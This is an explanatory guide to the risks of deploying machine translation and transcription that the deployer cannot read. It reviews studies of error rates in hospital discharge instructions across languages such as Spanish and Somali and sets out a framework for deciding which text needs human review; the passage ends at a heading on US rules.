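# Deploying AI output in languages and forms the deployer cannot check

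## What it means to deploy output you cannot read

Hospitals, public agencies, broadcasters and companies use AI to translate documents, transcribe speech and generate sign language video, often with nobody on staff who can compare the result with the original. A clinic may give a patient discharge instructions in Somali that no one there can read, and a city may post flood warnings in nine languages when its staff speak only two of them. Whoever approves such material has to base the decision on something other than reading it.

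The *source* is the original text, speech or signing. The *output* is the translation, transcript or signed video that the AI system produces from it. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that decides to give the output to others and is responsible for it. The *recipient* is the person who reads, hears or watches the output and acts on it.

A nurse who types a sentence into a phone and shows a patient the translation is a deployer, just as an institution with a policy is. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Few had any formal training, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT. Machine translation is also built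 into websites and other software, so a recipient may not know that a machine produced the text.

### From source to output

Current machine translation systems are neural networks. Developers train them on millions of sentence pairs, each consisting of a sentence and its translation, until the network can turn a new sentence into numbers and produce a translation from those numbers piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are short words or fragments of words from a fixed list. At each step the network calculates a probability for every token on the list,

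p(next token | source, output so far),

and the system adds one of the likelier tokens and repeats the calculation.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also works token by token. It is trained mainly by predicting the next token in ordinary text, most of it in a few widely spoken languages. It can translate because that text includes translations and because its developers then train it to follow instructions.

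Speech recognition software cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy at different pitches in each slice. A neural network then converts the measurements into text. Many recognisers produce that text step by step, as a translation system does, so a mumbled or noisy stretch can come out as a well-formed sentence.

The formula shows why the sentences are good even when the content is wrong. Each token depends on both the source and the words already produced, and those words are usually enough to keep the grammar in order. If the source has little influence, because the training data held few examples of the language or because the audio is poor, the system still completes a plausible sentence. Older translation systems, which assembled their output from stored phrases, tended to fail visibly, with scrambled word order and stray foreign words. *Fluency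 Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) summarised early research showing that neural systems were consistently more fluent than their predecessors, but could produce fluent text unrelated to the input when they had too little training data or the material came from an unfamiliar field. Readers can therefore mostly no longer rely on garbled text to warn them of a bad translation.

### Faithfulness, fluency and kinds of error

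*Faithfulness* is how fully and correctly the output conveys the meaning of the source. Translation researchers often call it adequacy. *Fluency* is how naturally the output reads, whether or not it is faithful. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that the two call for different evidence. A reader can judge fluency from the output alone but also needs the source to judge faithfulness.

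Their example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which leaves open whose proposal it was. A translation that makes it Mohan's adds a fact, though it may well read more clearly than the original. Some languages force such a choice, for instance by marking gender where English does not, and several different translations can then be equally faithful.

Output can be unfaithful in several ways. An *omission* leaves out something in the source. A *mistranslation* conveys it wrongly, for example by changing the dose or the person. A *reversal* is a mistranslation that gives the opposite meaning, such as permission instead of prohibition. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a reversal from a test of Google Translate on emergency department instructions. The English instruction was to "hold" the kidney medicine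 until the patient had spoken to their kidney doctor, but the Chinese translation was an instruction to keep taking it. Clinicians understand "hold" to mean "stop for now", so one rereading the English would have had little reason to suspect an error.

A *hallucination* is content in the output that has no basis in the source. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on translation from Sinhala to English, separates output with no link to the source from output that stays on topic but fabricates specifics such as names and numbers. It also covers fluent sentences in which the participants have swapped roles. A patient would be puzzled by a discharge sheet that had turned into a recipe, but not by a sensible one with a changed number. Software has trouble with such cases too. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), earlier detection methods scored only about 50% on hallucinations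 that kept some connection to the source, and the text that large language models add is often of this kind. Omissions are also hard to notice, because the sentence that remains is grammatical. *M²PO* (2025) describes both hallucinations and omissions as masked by fluency.

Any of these errors is a *critical error* if it could cause the recipient to be harmed, lose a right or make a wrong decision. The number of words affected is a poor guide to whether an error is critical, since a missing "not" is enough.

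### Four positions

How much deployers can check for themselves depends on what they can read and whether they still have the source. Robertson, Deng and colleagues observed in *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation* that people who use machine translation often don't know the source language, the target language or both. Adding the case where the source no longer exists gives four positions a deployer can be in.

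**The deployer can read the source but not the output.** A hospital that translates its instructions into Somali is in this position, as are most organisations that publish information for a linguistic minority. The staff know what the text should convey, but they cannot tell whether the translation conveys it or reads fluently.

**The deployer can read the output but not the source.** Police officers are in this position when they read a suspect's posts in translation. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A reader who sees only the translation can judge its fluency and may easily mistake that for accuracy.

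**The deployer can read both the source and the output but no longer has the source.** A doctor may understand every word of a transcript and still be unable to check it because someone has deleted the recording. The doctor can then rely only on memory and a sense of what the patient probably said.

**The deployer reads neither language.** An English-speaking company might run a marketplace where buyers in France read translated descriptions from sellers in Korea. The company has only indirect evidence about the text it publishes, and it may also be getting worse translations. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and found lower average scores for the pairs without English. The two groups of pairs came from different collections of text, which may explain some of the gap.

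When two people talk through a translation app, each is both a deployer and a recipient. Each reads their own messages in the original and the other person's in translation, so neither reads both versions of the same message.

### Why the recipient seldom catches the error

A deployer who cannot read the output cannot rely on the recipient to notice errors. The recipient knows the language but normally has no source to compare the output with, and a fluent error gives them no reason to ask for the source.

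Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, set up 19 role-played chats in which one person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, with Google Translate in between. In one chat, the person playing a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an adrenaline injector. The Igbo speaker playing the nanny took the translation to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle the children. The parent read this as reassurance about the allergy. Afterwards the Igbo speaker told the researchers that he had understood everything, until they showed him the transcript. Such undetected misreadings were rare. More often, people noticed that a message was odd but could not tell whether the software or the other person was at fault. In one case, a tenant's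 polite question about when someone could fix the ceiling was translated as "Please hurry up", and the landlord attributed the tone to the tenant.

Having the source text does not help a recipient who cannot read it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker. The visitors saw each of her messages in Spanish and in English and chose which of two pictures it described. The researchers had planted errors in two of the four translations. One translated the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggests a wall of sticky notes rather than the lettered floor she had walked on.

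Visitors with good Spanish noticed the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but missed the wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish rated the faulty translations about as highly as the correct ones, even when other English speakers had already picked out the English as clumsy. This group had only 63 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. The kind of error did not significantly affect how confident people felt in their choice of picture. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish relied on the translations more because they had no way to assess them than because they trusted them.

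The earlier survey by Martindale and Carpuat suggests that seeing a correct translation may not much reduce readers' trust in a system that has produced a fluent but wrong one. Its 89 participants read a series of machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 among participants who read a garbled passage, but by only 0.21 among those who read a fluent passage with the wrong meaning. The smaller drop did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. The survey was a pilot with only one passage of each kind, and some participants may not have noticed that the human translation contradicted the machine's.

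### One sentence, three errors

Suppose that a hospital ward writes this for a patient going home:

*Stop taking the blue tablets on Friday, do not drive for 48 hours, and call the ward if your leg swells.*

The system produces a Somali sentence that means:

*Keep taking the blue tablets after Friday with food, and call the ward if your leg swells.*

The driving ban has gone, "stop" has become "keep", and "with food" comes from nowhere.

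| Error | A nurse who reads only the English | The patient, who reads only the Somali | A person who reads both, with both texts in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: no driving ban | Might spot that "48" appears nowhere in the Somali | Sees a complete sentence with no gap | Notices |
| Reversal: "stop" becomes "keep" | Sees no sign of it | Might wonder, if the tablets run out on Friday or a doctor gave other advice aloud | Notices |
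| Hallucination: "with food" | Sees no sign of it | Sees ordinary advice about tablets | Notices |

The nurse has only one clue, a numeral that looks the same in both languages, and would have none if the ward had written "two days". To spot the other clue, the patient has to know something from outside the text. If the English original later went missing, a bilingual doctor who found the Somali sheet in the patient's file would be little better off than the patient. The doctor might have medical reasons to doubt the part about the tablets, but could not tell from the sheet that there had ever been a driving ban.

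### Low-resource languages

The languages that deployers are least able to read are often those in which AI systems perform worst. A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text, or little recorded speech or signing, on which to train and test AI systems. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language company RWS, places Tagalog, which has roughly 80 million speakers, in its lowest tier because the Philippine internet is largely in English. It places Icelandic, which has about 370,000 speakers, one tier higher.

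Researchers had 53 models translate difficult English sentences into 29 languages and back, and a panel of AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that serves as a rough stand-in for training data. English accounts for 41% of those pages and Fijian for about 0.0001%. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite its tiny web presence, and the researchers point to the translated texts and institutional support that come with being an official EU language. The gap between large and small languages is narrowing as new models come out.

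Scarce data also affects how models split text into tokens. Qian and Scherrer tokenized 3,000 sentences in each of 13 languages and measured how much of each model's token list each language used. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew used notably little in nearly every model, and translation scores were lower for pairs that included them. When a model has few tokens for a language, it has to split the text into small fragments. The correlation between token use and translation scores held for all but one of the models, but it does not isolate the cause. Distance between languages also seems to matter, since Chinese to French scored lower than French to Italian, although all three languages have plenty of text.

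Translation quality also depends on direction, and the hospital translating from English into Somali needs the weaker one. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. The systems were markedly worse at translating out of English than into it, especially for low-resource languages, and none reached the study's threshold for usable text when translating into Somali. That threshold is based on word overlap with human translations, and the researchers call it somewhat arbitrary.

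A language's inclusion in a provider's list of supported languages is therefore weak evidence of quality. At least one commercial system now supports nearly every language in that test set, but when Bansal and colleagues asked two of the models for Kurmanji Kurdish, they got Sorani, a different variety of Kurdish. A deployer who reads neither could have published the text without noticing the error. Low-resource languages are also harder to test, because some widely used automatic scores do not cover them adequately, and the researchers expected human evaluators to be hard to find for some of the languages.

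## How often machine translation is wrong, by language

Machine translation error rates vary so much by language, text and system that an overall figure is of little use to a deployer. The best evidence comes from studies of hospital discharge instructions, which tell patients how to look after themselves at home. Several research teams have had bilingual readers compare machine translations of these instructions with the English, and some have also had professional translations of the same instructions scored.

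Early studies tested Google Translate. Khoong and colleagues (2019) found that it translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) reported accuracy ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian.

### Discharge instructions at a Seattle hospital

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to families in 2023 and 2024. Professional translators and a machine each translated all 34 sets into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

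The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system built only for translation. It is not a large language model, so the results do not show how well ChatGPT or its competitors would have translated. The hospital's language staff had preferred it to a language model in a small trial, and the hospital's informatics leaders worried that a language model would hallucinate. The team tried to improve the system by giving it the hospital's own translated leaflets, but bilingual staff found that this helped only with Vietnamese. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali.

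The researchers cut the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. A second group of professional translators, two for each language, compared each translated section with the English without knowing who or what had translated it. They scored fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of any errors from 1 to 5. A severity score of 1 meant an error would harm the patient, 2 that it would impair care and 3 that it would delay care. Martos and colleagues called errors at these three levels "clinically impactful". When a translator was unsure of an error's effect, two paediatricians decided.

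In one example, an English sheet reminded parents to check before each feed that a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, was in the right place. The translation called it a "test tube". In another sheet, the "changes in sensation" that a patient could expect after surgery became "changes in poetry". A third translation kept the words "I do not feel good" from a treatment plan but left out the advice to take rescue medication.

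In Spanish, 7% of sections contained a clinically impactful error, whether a machine or a professional had translated them. In the other languages, such errors were much more common in machine translations than in professional ones, affecting 41% of sections against 14% in Vietnamese, 52% against 20% in Chinese, and 92% against 13% in Somali.

The Somali machine translations were also clumsy, averaging 2.08 out of 5 for fluency. Many Somali parents would have noticed something was wrong with the text, even if they could not tell what the English original meant.

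Professional translators made clinically impactful errors in every language, including in one of every five Chinese sections. A deployer should therefore compare a machine's error rate with that of professionals, since a standard of zero errors would rule them out too. The machine's share of sections with such errors was no higher than the professionals' in Spanish, but it was 27 percentage points higher in Vietnamese, 32 in Chinese and 79 in Somali.

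Without machine translation, many patients would still not have received a professional translation. Martos and colleagues say that a professional translation commonly takes several days, by which time the family has gone home. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their instructions in it.

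The Seattle study covered one product at one children's hospital, and the scorers may sometimes have recognised machine translations by their style. Because different people scored each language, comparing machine with professional translations within a language is more reliable than comparing results across languages, such as Chinese and Vietnamese.

### From sections to whole documents

Patients receive whole documents, and a document with several sections has several chances to contain an error. If each section has the same probability *p* of a clinically impactful error, and errors in different sections are independent, the probability that a document of *n* sections contains at least one is

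1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Seattle instructions averaged about 4.35 sections each (148 / 34). With *p* at 7%, the formula gives 1 − 0.93^4.35, or about 27%. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 8 of the 34 machine-translated Spanish documents (23.5%). The table applies the same calculation to the other languages, using the rounded section rates.

| Language | Translator | Sections with a clinically impactful error | Documents expected to have one, if errors were independent | Documents that had one |
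|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Machine | 7% | 27% | 24% |
| Spanish | Professional | 7% | 27% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | Machine | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Vietnamese | Professional | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| Chinese | Machine | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Chinese | Professional | 20% | 62% | 59% |
| Somali | Machine | 92% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| Somali | Professional | 13% | 45% | 32% |

The observed share is below the expected share in every row, partly because errors cluster. A text full of abbreviations may cause several translation errors, but a document with three bad sections still counts only once. The documents also varied in length from 76 to 1,177 words, and many of the errors fall in the long ones, which also count only once each. For machine Spanish, the formula predicts about nine faulty documents and there were eight, a difference that chance alone could explain.

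In Spanish, the professional and machine translations each had ten faulty sections, but the professionals' errors fell in four documents and the machine's in eight. Twice as many families would therefore have gone home with a faulty sheet from the machine. With only 34 documents, this difference too could be due to chance (*p* = 0.22).

A deployer needs to know what unit an error rate refers to. At 7% per section, a ten-section document would have about an even chance of containing a clinically impactful error if errors were independent. The same care applies to accuracy per sentence, which some of the studies of language models report.

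### Language models in Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Russian

Machine translation has come closest to professional work in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 real instruction sheets from a Boston emergency department. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations average scores of at least 4.8 out of 5 in every category. One reviewer marked one sheet as substandard because of its term for "concussion", but on review the team accepted the term as one of several in use.

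That left no unacceptable translations in the sample, but the true rate may be above zero. If 3% of all such translations were unacceptable, a random sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty. The study also had no human translations for comparison, and the team had refined its instructions to the model on earlier batches of sheets, which a nurse using a phone would not do.

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract, compares GPT-4o and Google Translate with professional medical interpreters. The two systems translated 53 real instruction sheets, with the physicians' spelling mistakes left in, into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Both were "non-inferior" to the interpreters on adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages, and the rate of clinically significant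 errors did not differ significantly between machine and human. The interpreters who scored the translations often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

The Chinese result is much better than Seattle's, but the test was easier to pass. Non-inferior means that the machine scored no more than a chosen margin below the human, and the margin here was 0.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.2 in Seattle. The human versions also came from interpreters, who are trained mainly for speech, rather than translators. Language models alone can't explain the improvement, because Google Translate also passed.

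In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 and Google Translate translated emergency department instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both systems translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the figures were about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to *Beyond translation*, a review by Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026). The reviewers attribute the lower Russian scores to complicated sentences written by clinicians, but that can be only part of the explanation, because the systems translated the same instructions into all three languages.

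At 89% accuracy per sentence, a ten-sentence instruction sheet would contain at least one inaccurate sentence about 69% of the time if errors were independent. But most of the inaccuracies were harmless, and at most 6% of the instruction sets contained an error that could have hurt a patient.

### Languages with mixed results

Studies that include less widely supported languages show large differences between languages, even within one model. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and professional linguists translated 20 short texts from a children's hospital into six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations without knowing which were GPT-4o's.

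GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional ones. Its Arabic and Chinese translations were also generally below professional standard, but by less. It was about level with the professionals in Spanish and Bengali. The Bengali result is surprising because researchers have usually counted Bengali as a low-resource language, but matching the professionals there was a modest achievement, since their translations averaged only 3.5.

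The team tested a third method, in which linguists corrected GPT-4o's drafts. Raters scored the corrected versions at least as high as the professional translations for overall quality in all six languages, and the linguists took an average of 7.1 minutes per text instead of 16.8. However, the corrected Somali texts fell short of the professional translations on adequacy and fluency. The Somali drafts were among the worst, yet linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting each one. They may have missed some errors, but the study was not designed to test this.

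Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Medical translators found potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese translations by Copilot and Google Translate, many involving abbreviations or the explanation of a diagnosis. They found none in GPT-4's output or in any of the Vietnamese translations. The overall average scores were close, at 3.79 for GPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher than Google Translate only in Albanian.

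Comparing the clean Vietnamese result with Seattle's 41% does not show that the problem has gone away. Wu and colleagues used only four instruction sheets, the longest 109 words, so each tool produced 12 translations across the three languages. A tool that made a harmful error in one sheet out of five would still have about a 7% chance of producing 12 translations without one. The Seattle figure also includes errors that would only delay care.

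### Other medical documents

Machine translation still makes mistakes in technical text, even for languages with plenty of training data. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used the translation service DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English in January 2026. Eight radiologists in Heidelberg made 520 assessments, rating the translation good or excellent in 65.2% of them and poor or unusable in 11.2%.

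The worst errors changed the diagnosis or the body part. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. It also confused a joint within a finger or toe with one at the base of a toe. An English-speaking doctor would take either error for an ordinary finding.

The 11.2% figure is less reliable than it looks because the radiologists barely agreed on scores. When all eight rated the same 30 reports, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.078, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much more on which words to correct, so a deployer will probably learn more by asking reviewers for corrections than by asking for scores out of five.

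*Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026) cites an evaluation of 400 radiology translations by GPT-4o. Accuracy differed significantly between target languages, and some errors were potentially harmful, although readers generally found the text easy to read.

We have less evidence about summaries of medical consultations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, tested six systems on translating two invented summaries into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. They measured how closely the wording matched a professional translation. This does not give an error rate, because a correct translation can use different words. In Chinese, the match was much poorer for a specialist's letter than for a plain summary written for the patient. The professional Arabic translation had begun as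 an AI draft. Li and colleagues say this is now common practice, which will make purely human translations harder to find for comparison.

All these studies concern written text. Evidence on live conversation is thinner still, as *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026) points out.

### Newer models and low-resource languages

The language models in the discharge studies date from 2023 and 2024, and later models are better. The improvement in low-resource languages is harder to judge, because most of the recent tests rely on automatic scores.

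*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging medical result. The study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 health leaflets in eight languages. Each model translated a leaflet and then translated it back into English, and software scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning, out of 1. Tagalog and Haitian Creole together averaged 0.952, compared with 0.948 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese, a difference that was not statistically significant.

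No bilingual person checked the translations, and the researchers acknowledge that such scores can miss an invented dose or a "take" mistranslated as "do not take". The leaflets were public, so the models may have seen them and their professional translations during training. A leaflet written for the public is also tidier than a sheet typed at the end of a shift. Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that their data cannot justify relaxing the human review that US rules require for critical medical documents.

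Outside medicine, *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well older and newer models translate plain-language summaries of scientific papers between English and six African languages. On an automatic score tuned for African languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 68.3 across both directions and the older GPT-4o averaged 65.4. The gain was far larger for English into Amharic, from 52.7 to 66.6, than for English into Hausa, from 62.2 to 64.8.

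Differences between current models are also larger in these languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated texts through series of languages and back, then scored the results. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 in well-resourced languages and 75.4 in African and South American ones, where the next-best model averaged 43.7. A deployer who picks a model for its performance in Spanish or Chinese could therefore get a poor one for Quechua.

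*Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents a translation system for 1,600 languages. Human raters compared it with earlier systems in 57 language pairings, and the average rating rose from 2.67 to 3.38 out of 5. For translation from better-resourced languages into low-resource ones, it rose from 1.61 to 2.99. The developers describe the overall change as a step from "useless" to "useful" for many pairings, but only halfway to a score of 4, which they call "really good".

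A deployer cannot infer translation quality in one low-resource language from quality in another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash translate 50 English sentences into two West African languages, and asked speakers to rate the results. The systems averaged between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 in Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, and between 1.0 and 2.2 in Fongbe, which has 2.3 million. Raters preferred GPT-4o Mini in Hausa and Gemini in Fongbe. Each language had only three raters, and the Fongbe raters were less confident reading their own language, which schools seldom teach in written form.

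The most recent check of Somali translation for hospitals was small and informal. Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, had the hospital's translators put phrases from ChatGPT and Google Translate back into English without seeing the originals. The translators found nonsense and invented words in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya. Jue does not give error counts or the version of ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have repeated the full Seattle comparison in Somali with a 2026 model, so a hospital considering one today has no measured rate to replace the 92%.

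## Deciding which material needs a human reader

If professionals checked every translation, hospitals would avoid many of these errors, but families would often go home before the text was ready. Deployers therefore have to choose what their few qualified readers check. A *qualified reader* knows the subject and understands both the source and the output well enough to judge whether the output is faithful.

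Whether a text needs a human reader depends on how bad a critical error would be, whether the recipient could notice it and ask about it, whether anyone could undo the harm, how often the system makes mistakes in the text's language, and how soon a qualified reader could check the text.

### Sorting the material

The deployer starts by finding the passages in the source where one wrong word could do the most harm. Numbers, dates, negatives, drug names and instructions about who must act deserve the most attention. The type of document is a poor guide to this risk. Kokorelias and colleagues put scheduling and administrative notices in the low-risk group of their framework for health care, where staff may use AI translation after basic checks. But an appointment letter may also tell the patient to stop taking a blood thinner five days beforehand. Sorting passages is safer than sorting whole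 documents. The parking directions can go out at once, while the line about the blood thinner goes to a human reader.

Simple text can still need a human reader. According to the US government guide *Introduction to translation technology*, machine translation is accurate for simple and routine text but may struggle with complex or idiomatic language. Complexity therefore helps predict how likely an error is, but an error in even a simple instruction like "take one tablet" could be serious. The limits developers set on use are also vague. Google restricts its sign language tool to "low-stakes" uses and OpenAI warns against relying on its speech recogniser, Whisper, in high-risk settings, but the deployer still has to decide which uses are low-stakes or high-risk.

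Recipients are more likely to notice an error that conflicts with something they already know, such as a clinic appointment on a Sunday. They also need someone to ask. A misunderstanding at a pharmacy counter may be noticed within a minute, but a family reading a sheet at midnight needs a phone line that someone answers in Somali.

Some errors are easy to correct. A city can fix a library's opening hours on its website as soon as someone complains, but it cannot call back people after a flood warning has sent them the wrong way. If the error is in a printed sheet or a forwarded message, the deployer can issue a correction but cannot know who still has the old version.

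The answers so far depend mostly on the text, so a deployer can work them out once for all languages. The error rate has to be found separately for each language, using the same system, translation direction and type of text. Without that figure, it is prudent to assume that errors are common. The wait for a qualified reader also varies by language, and the deployer needs to know whether it will end before the recipient has to act. A reader who is free on Thursday can check a leaflet about next month's clinic in time, but not instructions for tablets the patient takes tonight.

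| Text | Worst plausible error | Could the recipient notice and ask? | Could the deployer undo the harm? | Reasonable route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking directions | The family drives to the wrong entrance | Yes, on arrival | Yes | Machine translation, labelled as such |
| Appointment reminder | Wrong date or missing preparation | Sometimes | Usually, by rebooking | Approved template with the date in numerals |
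| Discharge instructions | Wrong dose or missing warning | Seldom | Often not | Approved template, or a human check |
| Consent form for surgery | The patient agrees to something they have not understood | Seldom | No | Human translation in advance, and an interpreter |
| Flood warning | People move towards the water | Not in time | No | Messages translated and checked before the flood season |

### Alternatives to an unchecked translation

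Hospitals reuse much of the text they give patients. Of the 34 instruction sets in the Seattle study, 27 consisted of templates, six were free text and one combined the two. Martos and colleagues avoided sampling the same template twice, so templates may well make up a larger share of the sheets that families receive. A hospital can pay one professional to translate a template and another to check it, then hand out the result for years.

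Approved templates also have weaknesses. Any mistake reaches every family that gets the sheet, and the translation goes out of date when someone revises only the English. Staff who cannot read Somali may pick up the wrong sheet, so each page needs an English title and a version number. Anything a doctor types into the template is new text and needs sorting like any other. Hospitals also tend to have the least approved text in the languages where they need it most. Seattle Children's Hospital could supply 1,917 professionally translated documents in Spanish to adapt its translation system, but only 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese.

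Staff can simplify the source text without knowing any other language. They can spell out abbreviations, split long sentences and replace "hold your kidney medicine" with "stop taking your kidney medicine until your kidney doctor tells you to start again". This helps English-speaking patients too. But clearer English cannot make up for a system that translates poorly into Somali.

Another option is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine draft. Brewster and colleagues found that this took linguists less than half as long as translating from scratch. But both methods took only minutes, while hospitals commonly wait days for a translation, so most of the delay must come from finding a translator and waiting for a turn. Post-editing will therefore shorten the wait much more at a hospital with translators on call than at one without. Martos and colleagues say professional translations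 can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances.

When no text will be ready in time, an interpreter can go through the English sheet with the family by phone. Kokorelias and colleagues also recommend "teach-back", in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. The interpreter can then tell the nurse what the patient has understood. The family can ask questions, but will have only the English sheet to reread at home.

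Many patients get material only in English. About 28.5 million people in the US have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). A family given only an English sheet may ask a child or a neighbour to translate it, or use a phone app, so they may still see a machine translation even if they aren't given one.

The cost of providing no language help is clearer for speech than for text. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, describes 35 US malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved significant language barriers. Together they cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 cases the provider had not used a competent interpreter, and in 12 a relative or friend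 had interpreted, including two children. Lawsuits are too unusual a sample to show how often such harm occurs. The guide also cites Karliner and colleagues (2017), who found that easier access to interpreters during a hospital stay reduced readmissions, saving an estimated net $161,404 a month per hospital.

### A comparison for Spanish and Somali

Suppose that a family is leaving hospital this evening with a sheet that no approved template covers. The expected harm of each option is roughly

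*w* + *q* × *h*,

where *w* is the probability that the family comes to harm because it has no text it can read, *q* is the probability that the translation contains a clinically impactful error, and *h* is the probability that such an error harms the family.

The values of *q* come from the Seattle study, in which such errors affected 8 of 34 machine-translated documents in Spanish and 33 of 34 in Somali. For professional translations, the counts were 4 and 11. The other numbers are invented for illustration. In this example, *h* is 10%, and *w* is 1.5% if the translation arrives the next morning, 3% if it takes three days and 8% if it never arrives. A corrected machine draft is assumed to be as accurate as a professional translation.

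| Option | Families harmed per 1,000, Spanish | Families harmed per 1,000, Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation tonight | 24 | 97 |
| Machine draft, corrected by the next morning | 27 | 47 |
| Professional translation after three days | 42 | 62 |
| English sheet only | 80 | 80 |

On these numbers, the hospital should release the Spanish translation tonight but wait for a corrected Somali one, because releasing the unchecked Somali sheet is worse than releasing the English sheet alone.

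*h* is the hardest value to estimate, but it does not have to be exactly 10% for the best choice to differ between the languages. Waiting until morning is better when the reduction in *q*, multiplied by *h*, is greater than 1.5%. That is true for Somali once *h* exceeds about 2.3%, and for Spanish once it exceeds about 12.7%. Between those values, waiting is better for Somali and releasing tonight is better for Spanish.

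A small change could reverse the Spanish result. If a translator could correct the draft within a few hours, and this reduced the harm from waiting from 15 families per 1,000 to below about 12, waiting would be better in Spanish too. The Somali figure for tonight may be too high, because the machine's Somali was clumsy enough that some families would distrust the sheet and ignore it. They would then be in much the same position as families with only the English.

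An approved template would harm fewer families than any option in the table, because nobody would have to wait. Even if it had as many errors as ordinary professional translations, it would harm about 12 families per 1,000 in Spanish and 32 per 1,000 in Somali.

The calculation also counts every harm equally and leaves out what families want. Martos and colleagues warn against assuming how families weigh quality against speed, so a hospital could ask families directly.

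### The US rule on human review

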